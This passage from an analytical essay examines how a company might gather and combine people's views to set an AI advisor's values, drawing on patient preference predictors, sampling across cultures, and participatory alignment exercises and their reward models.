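The company also decides which questions to put to the predictor and in what order. Suppose the system could urge the daughter to stay, urge her to go, or give no advice, and the district contains three equal groups:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Stay | Go | No advice |
| Group B | Go | No advice | Stay |
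| Group C | No advice | Stay | Go |

Two thirds of the residents prefer "stay" to "go", two thirds prefer "go" to "no advice", and two thirds prefer "no advice" to "stay". If the company wants "go" to win, it can first compare "stay" with "no advice", and then compare the winner, "no advice", with "go". It can get either of the other results by changing the order, without misreporting any majority.

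Organisers of ordinary votes can use the same trick, but they have to guess how each round will go, and the voters may demand a different order. An owner with a perfect predictor doesn't have to guess, and the residents may not know that a comparison took place. A more accurate predictor is more useful to an owner who wants a particular result.

### Predicting what patients would choose

Doctors have debated a real version of this problem for almost twenty years. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026), between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make an important medical decision when they face one. A relative usually decides for them, and in many countries must try to choose as the patient would have, a standard ethicists call "substituted judgement". *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into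 a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that others should act on the answer. Better prediction helps only with the factual question.

Relatives are not very good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler's *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) describes their 2006 review of 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations, and their relatives or other chosen representatives guessed their answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the guesses were right about 68 per cent of the time. Representatives whom the patients had picked themselves did no better than the next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help. If people who have known a patient for decades get about one answer in three wrong, a kind stranger's guesses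 about the farming district deserve little confidence.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a simple rule based on the preferences of the American public, with no information about the individual patients. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 per cent chance that they would afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate. On a set of mostly easier scenarios, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the relatives were right 78.4 per cent of the time.

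This is an impressive result for projection, but equal accuracy doesn't mean the errors fall on the same people. In one American survey, 75 per cent of adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that follows the majority is wrong for everyone in the other quarter, whereas relatives might predict some of their wishes correctly. Shalowitz and colleagues had no data to adjust the rule for cultural and religious groups with different wishes.

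More recent predictors use more information. In 2024, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed training a language model on a patient's own emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, objected that such a "digital twin" would not respect the patient's autonomy, partly because it couldn't understand the reasons behind the patient's preferences. A year later they and their colleagues built a predictor themselves, using other machine-learning methods and data from 1,811 Swiss respondents to a survey of health and ageing. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports that it was right up to 70.6 per cent of the time about whether people would want resuscitation if their hearts stopped, more often than their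 partners were. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, found that GPT-4, now an old model, was about 70 per cent accurate when it had seen some of a person's other choices.

These figures come from different tests, so they don't establish which method is best. None of the methods is close to perfect. *Patient preference predictors revisited* notes that no clinic had adopted a predictor 18 years after the original proposal.

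### Whether prediction respects a patient's autonomy

Earp and colleagues reply that the objection about reasons would also count against relatives. If a son remembers that his mother didn't want a ventilator but doesn't know why, few people would think the doctors failed to respect her by listening to him. This is a good defense of any predictor that uses evidence about the particular patient, but a weaker defense of one that uses only her age, sex and religion.

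Part of the disagreement is about what autonomy means. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes autonomy as authenticity, where a decision fits the patient's preferences, from autonomy as sovereignty, where the patient makes the decision. An accurate predictor can help with authenticity, but neither a predictor nor a relative can provide sovereignty.

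Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may be useful when a patient has left no instructions, but they rank even a highly accurate prediction below an advance directive, a document in which people set out the treatment they want in case they can't decide later. Their first reason is that a directive is more direct evidence of what the patient wanted. Their second is that a directive is also a decision the patient made. Here they follow the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". Dworkin makes the same point about contracts. Perfect accuracy would remove the first reason, but the prediction still wouldn't be a decision the patient made.

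In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer that campaigns for advance directives have had limited success for decades. They favour using predictors alongside relatives and doctors. They also mention that a predictor could draft a directive, which the person would correct and approve while still able to. The approved draft would be the person's own decision.

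People can also decide in advance whether they want a predictor used for them. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, cite a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9 per cent would want one to help with decisions if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2 per cent would not. If use is voluntary, a hospital can respect both groups. If it applied the majority's preference to everyone, it would be predicting whether each person consents to a predictor instead of asking them.

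In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 relatives who had made such decisions also supported the idea, but they thought that relatives should decide how to use the predictions. Some feared that hospitals would use the predictions to refuse expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities. Refolo and colleagues found a related worry in the literature, that predictors would give doctors more power and families less.

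Even what to predict is open to dispute. A patient might have refused a drug only because she was terrified of needles. Earp and colleagues would predict the treatment that fits her deeper values rather than the refusal she would have given. This idealisation requires somebody to judge which of her wishes count as deeper. Nobody can check the result with her while she is ill, and even if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants.

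### Most absent groups can answer

The case for these predictors starts from a patient who can't speak, but the woman in the farming district can. If the company followed the order of priority that Funer and Hempeler apply to patients, it would ask her first, then look for what she had said in the past, and predict her wishes only if neither was possible. The argument for predicting patients' wishes applies much better to infants, people not yet born, and tribes that outsiders can't safely contact. For these groups a prediction may be the best anyone can do, although checking it will be as hard as it is with an unconscious patient.

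The company still can't ask everyone all 10,000 questions. It could ask the residents which kinds of question they would let it predict their answers to, show them the predicted answers, and let them correct those answers or withdraw. The predictions would work rather like a drafted directive. Most residents wouldn't read most of the answers, but they would have authorised the arrangement and could end it.

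If the predictor were always right, and everyone could see that, several objections would disappear. Minorities would no longer suffer from a rule that suits the majority, and the resident who lost by 40 to 60 would have no reason to suspect the count. A false prediction could no longer make itself come true. But the residents still wouldn't have agreed to anything, they couldn't stop a company that ignored them, and they wouldn't have had the discussion that might have changed their minds. The company could still choose between two predictions that would each come true, and controlling the order of the questions would help it more than before.

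How much this matters depends on what the company does with the answers. Lazar and Manuali think equality and authorisation matter much more when a state uses force than when someone sets a chatbot's conversational norms. If the system only offers advice, and the daughter can easily ignore it or say it's wrong about her family, she loses little by not being asked, provided the company predicts the district's views well. If an AI enforced rules that she and her parents couldn't escape, even a perfect prediction of their wishes wouldn't give it the right to do so.

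## How many people, from how many cultures, a process needs to ask

A company can't ask everyone, so it has to choose between asking many people in a few places and asking a few people in many places. The second is usually much better for learning what humanity as a whole thinks.

### Many cultures or many people

Suppose the company wants to know what percentage of the world's adults would have the system urge the daughter to decide for herself. Treat the world as a large number of cultures of about equal size. The company picks *K* of them at random and questions *n* random people in each. The variance of its estimate is

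τ²/*K* + σ²/(*nK*)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the cultures' true percentages, and σ is the standard deviation of individual answers within a culture. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error. The first term shrinks only when the company adds cultures. The second term depends on the total number of people, *nK*, whichever cultures they come from.

This example assumes that τ is 15 percentage points, so support in most cultures is within 15 points of the world figure. It uses 50 points for σ, the maximum for a yes-or-no question.

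| People | Cultures | People in each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 15.0 points |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.8 points |
| 10,000 | 50 | 200 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.2 points |

Nearly all the error in the first row comes from sampling only one culture, so interviewing a million more people from that culture would still leave the error at 15 points. The designs in the last two rows are equally accurate, although one requires ten times as many interviews.

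The advantage is smaller on questions where cultures hardly differ. If τ is 5 points, 10,000 people in 50 cultures give a standard error of 0.9 points, and 1,000 people in 100 cultures give 1.7. Extra people then help more than extra cultures. The company won't know τ in advance, but a small pilot in a dozen varied places would give a rough estimate.

The formula assumes that the company picks cultures at random, but hardly anyone does, because projects go where they have customers, translators and a good survey firm. If support in such places is 10 points above the world average, sampling 100 of them instead of 50 does not reduce that 10-point error. The formula also assumes that people are picked at random within each culture. Even a huge sample of volunteers can be badly unrepresentative, as Meng's identity shows, and the foreigners who are easiest to recruit tend to be educated people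 with more Western values. Finally, the formula assumes that the question means the same thing in every culture.

Adding a culture also costs more than adding a person, because the company must translate and test its questions and find local interviewers. If each new culture costs *C* and each interview costs *c*, the company gets the smallest error for its money with

*n* = (σ/τ) × √(*C*/*c*)

people in each culture. With invented costs of $20,000 for a culture and $20 for an interview, *n* is about 105. A budget of $1 million then covers 45 cultures, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. Spending the same money on 4,000 people in each of ten cultures would double the error.

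Real countries differ greatly in size, so a survey can reach most of humanity by including the largest ones. The United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) covered only 21 countries, but these represent 63 per cent of the world's population. Suppose the company surveyed such a set perfectly, and average support in the other countries was 15 points lower. Its world figure would be too high by 0.37 × 15, or about 5.6 points. The company would also know nothing definite about roughly three billion people. Even within the surveyed countries, a national sample of India, whose regions differ widely, could miss the farming district.

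### What a world lottery misses

A lottery among all eight billion people, like the one a commenter suggested to Phlebas, avoids the problem of choosing countries. For the world as a whole, 1,000 winners give a standard error of at most 1.6 points, lower than in any row of the table. The lottery would be expensive, though, because interviewers might travel to a new country and work in a new language for a single winner.

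The lottery does badly with small groups. A culture of one million people is one 8,000th of humanity, so the probability that 1,000 winners include none of its members is

(1 − 1/8,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.88

A lottery with 10,000 winners still has a 29 per cent chance of including no one from the farming district. The company would need about 24,000 winners for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one person from it. If the district has only 100,000 people, a lottery with 10,000 winners has an 88 per cent chance of missing it.

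These absences don't bias the world figure, because each person is equally likely to be sampled whatever their culture, and they barely change it. If everyone in a culture of one million changed their answer from yes to no, the percentage for humanity would fall by about a hundredth of a point. The company can therefore estimate the world average very well without knowing what this culture wants.

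Finding one member of a culture wouldn't help much either. The company needs about 100 people from a culture to estimate the percentage who hold a given view to within 10 points, with 95 per cent confidence. A lottery would have to pick 800,000 people to include that many from a culture of one million, and eight million people to include that many from the district.

### Extra interviews for small groups

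The usual remedy is oversampling, which means deliberately interviewing more members of a small group than its share of the population. Suppose the group is 1 per cent of a country and the company can afford 1,000 interviews there. These are the standard errors if opinion is evenly divided:

| Interviews with the small group | Interviews with everyone else | Error for the small group | Error for the country |
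|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 16 points | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 900 | 5 points | 1.7 points |
| 500 | 500 | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |

Moving 90 interviews to the small group makes its estimate about three times as accurate and barely reduces the accuracy of the national figure. To calculate the national figure, the company must weight the group's answers back down to 1 per cent, so that the extra interviews don't give the group more influence over it.

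Even a very large survey can include few people from a small group. The Anthropic Public Record, a survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, included 232 people in Alaska and 1,902 in New York. Anthropic weighted the survey to match the census, and the margins of error for individual states ranged from 2.6 to 9.1 points. Alaska has about 0.2 per cent of the country's people, so a strictly proportional sample would have included only about half as many Alaskans. A village district in Alaska would have supplied a handful of people at most.

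As the number of groups grows, it becomes harder to give each person equal weight and still collect enough data on each group. If humanity consisted of 8,000 cultures of a million people each, interviewing 100 people in each culture would take 800,000 interviews. The company could give every culture the same weight, but then someone in a culture of one million would count a thousand times as much as someone in a culture of one billion. If each person has equal weight, the small culture has almost no effect on any decision that applies to everyone, however thoroughly the company has studied that culture.

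Part of this conflict disappears if the company can give different advice in different places. It could use population weights for rules that must be the same everywhere, and each group's own answers for questions such as the one about the daughter. It would then need good estimates for many groups, and could take the interviews for them from the main survey. By the calculation about cultures and people, cutting a survey of 50 cultures from 200 people in each to 100 raises the standard error only from 2.18 to 2.24 points. This frees 5,000 interviews, enough for 100 people in each of 50 small groups.

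A company that surveyed 50 small groups would have to use their answers to predict the values of the thousands of other groups. It could test this method by leaving out each of the 50 in turn and predicting its values from the other 49, provided it had picked the 50 at random from a list of small groups.

### Whom real exercises have asked

Two older exercises set the pattern for collecting the public's views on how AI should behave. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, then trained a model on the most widely accepted rules. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), people from many countries talked to 21 language models, often about controversial subjects, and rated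 the answers.

More recent projects have asked people in more places. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had people rank possible answers to sensitive questions and compared the rankings with its written rules for its models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's Community Alignment, a collection of people's choices between answers. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* summarizes Global Dialogues, a year of repeated surveys and online discussions. The largest project is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, for which a chatbot interviewed users about their hopes and fears.

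| Exercise | Participants | Countries | Recruitment | Who was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 | 1 | A survey company, matching US adults on age, gender, income and region | Everyone abroad; Americans unfamiliar with generative AI |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75, by birth | Prolific, a website for paid research participants | People who don't speak English; too few non-Western and less educated people |
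| OpenAI | About 1,000 | 19 | A mixed pool, about a third of it in the US | People who can't read English |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 5 | A platform for paid data labelling | Everyone outside the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Global Dialogues | Over 6,000 in seven rounds | 70 | Prolific | People who don't take paid online surveys |
| Anthropic interviews | 80,508 | 159 | An invitation to all Claude users | Everyone who doesn't use Claude |

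The number of countries can overstate how broad a sample is when one country dominates. Suppose a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States and the rest were spread evenly over the other 18 countries. In a simple average of everyone's answers, the first term of the variance is τ² times the sum of the countries' squared shares, here 0.136. Seven countries of equal size would give about the same sum. With the earlier values of τ and σ, the standard error would be 5.8 points, compared with 3.8 if all 19 countries had equal shares. OpenAI could reduce the imbalance by weighting, but with fewer than 40 people in a typical country, each country's figure would be very rough.

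Global Dialogues spreads its participants much better. The Collective Intelligence Project describes one round as a stratified sample of 1,000 people from around 70 countries, or about 14 per country. If these were random people in randomly chosen countries, the standard error would be about 2.4 points, close to the best designs in the first table. But the participants come through Prolific, according to the project's *Global Dialogues*. Kirk and colleagues found that Prolific's workers outside the United States and Britain were mostly in Europe and North America, and had to set quotas to keep those regions from dominating. Quotas can balance continents, but the sample still leaves out people who don't use Prolific.

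Anthropic held its interviews in 70 languages, so participants didn't need to speak English. But about 23,000 of them were in North America and only about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, which has roughly three times as many people. A North American was more than 30 times as likely to take part as someone in sub-Saharan Africa. Two thousand interviews are enough for many purposes, and Anthropic could weight the regions by population. But weighting has the same limit here as it had with Facebook users in India. Anthropic suggests that its users in poorer countries are probably early adopters who are keener than others on new technology.

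Some exercises deliberately exclude people who know little about AI. Huang and colleagues screened out anyone who hadn't read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without the screen had produced poor data. They thought this wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, though 42 per cent had not.

The same rule would exclude many more people in poorer countries. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) draws on a survey of 41,113 adults in 35 countries and separate surveys in the United States. In the median middle-income country, 28 per cent had heard nothing about AI, compared with 9 per cent in the median high-income country. A company that wanted the views of people who haven't heard of AI could describe the family dispute without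 mentioning it. The company could then ask what a trusted adviser should say, which the daughter's grandmother can answer even if she has never heard of a chatbot.

Some of these projects could answer narrower questions well. For example, Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how much people differ within each of the five Community Alignment countries, so they also had YouGov survey nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people. Surveying 3,000 people per country is a good design for that question. It is less suited to estimating a world average. If those five countries were a random draw from the world, the formula would give a standard error of 6.7 points, three times that of 1,000 people in 100 cultures.

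### How a diverse panel's views get lost

Even a perfect panel can choose only from the options its organisers offer. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, people chose between answers that reflected different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and opinion varied widely within all five countries. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests in English. The models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

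When one of these models wrote four answers to the same request, the set included a traditional answer only 15 per cent of the time on average. So if a developer shows people four such answers about the daughter, all four may urge her to follow her own wishes. The farming district's residents will pick the best-written one, and the data will seem to show that they agree with everyone else. When Zhang and colleagues told a model to write four answers representing diverse values, a traditional answer appeared in 60 per cent of the sets.

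More is lost when developers combine people's choices. They usually train a reward model, which scores answers as people would, and then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores. In the standard version, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the two scores, *r*:

P(A preferred to B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

Suppose a panel has 300 members from farming cultures and 700 from elsewhere. Answer A tells the daughter to decide for herself, and B tells her to put her family first. If 80 per cent of the 700 prefer A and 80 per cent of the 300 prefer B, A wins by 620 votes to 380. The reward model learns to score A about 0.49 higher, and training pushes the chatbot towards A for everybody. The scores would be the same if every culture had split 62 to 38, so the developer couldn't tell from them that the two groups had opposite majorities.

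To test how the choice of panel affects other people, Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew small panels from their American and British participants, had each panel pick the language model with the best average rating, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Larger panels generally chose better. In the United States, panels of 100 white people made choices that were worse for people who weren't white, but seemed slightly better for the population as a whole than those of representative panels of 100, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the white panels. No single model suited most people, and even the most popular one had only a 45 per cent chance of being an American participant's first choice among the answers on offer.

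Huang and colleagues used a voting rule that gives minorities more protection. Software grouped participants who voted alike, which produced two groups. Each proposed rule was scored by multiplying the share who agreed in one group by the share in the other. A rule with 90 per cent support in one group and 20 per cent in the other would score 0.18. The cut-off was about 0.72, so a rule equally popular in both groups needed about 85 per cent support in each.

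This is much stricter than a simple majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The process protects only groups large enough for the software to find. If ten of 1,000 participants came from farming districts, the software would probably place them in a group of several hundred. If all ten objected to a rule, support in a group of 400 would fall by 2.5 percentage points.

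Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked for views that are lost when only one answer is kept. They asked 20 Malaysians from the country's main ethnic groups to judge three possible answers to each of 107 questions on subjects where background might matter. Three people judged each set of answers, and each could accept as many as they liked. On 79 per cent of the questions, at least two answers had majority support, so keeping only the most popular one would discard another that most judges accepted. For example, people may date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore.

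The 79 per cent figure is weaker evidence of cultural disagreement than it looks. The judges accepted 65 per cent of the answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80 per cent of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Participants' written reasons are better evidence, because some refer to local circumstances. Losing a second acceptable answer also does little harm to people who accept the first. The serious losses occur when a group rejects the winning answer. The study couldn't measure how often that happens, because each question had only three judges, assigned without regard to ethnicity. Chua and colleagues present the study as a diagnosis of how feedback is combined, and didn't train a reward model.

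A single reward model can fit people in different countries poorly. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested a general reward model against PRISM participants' choices in seven countries. Guessing would be right half the time, and the model was right 58.6 per cent of the time on average and only 51.6 per cent in Mexico. Training a separate version on each country's choices raised the average to 62.1 per cent, and the researchers' own method raised it to 63.4, but most of the errors remained. Several other countries had too few participants to be included.

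Their method also gives less weight to people's choices the more strongly the general model contradicts them, on the grounds that extreme disagreements are more likely to be mistakes or to make a model too one-sided. This may remove some careless answers, but it could also remove what is distinctive about the farming district if people there firmly prefer an answer that the general model scores very low.

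A reward model can also appear to understand a culture by relying on superficial clues. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested such models on questions about ten cultures. Values were the hardest subject, and accuracy on them varied most between cultures. Many models relied heavily on the language of an answer or an explicit mention of the culture. Such a model might reward advice to the daughter because it names her country, even if the advice would appal her parents.

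Developers can train several models instead of combining everyone's choices into one score. *PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained one model for each of the five countries in Community Alignment. On tests of personality, values, cultural norms and morality, these models matched the national populations better than the alternatives did, by about 9 per cent on average. The training data included explanations for people's choices that another language model had made up from their demographic details, so the models may have learned some stereotypes. In a model for all of India, the majority's choices can also still outweigh a minority's, as they can in a single model for the whole world.

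Separate models need data from each group, but perhaps less than expected. The median participant in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. If 100 residents of the farming district each made that many, they would supply 6,700 comparisons, about a quarter as many as PRISM contains.
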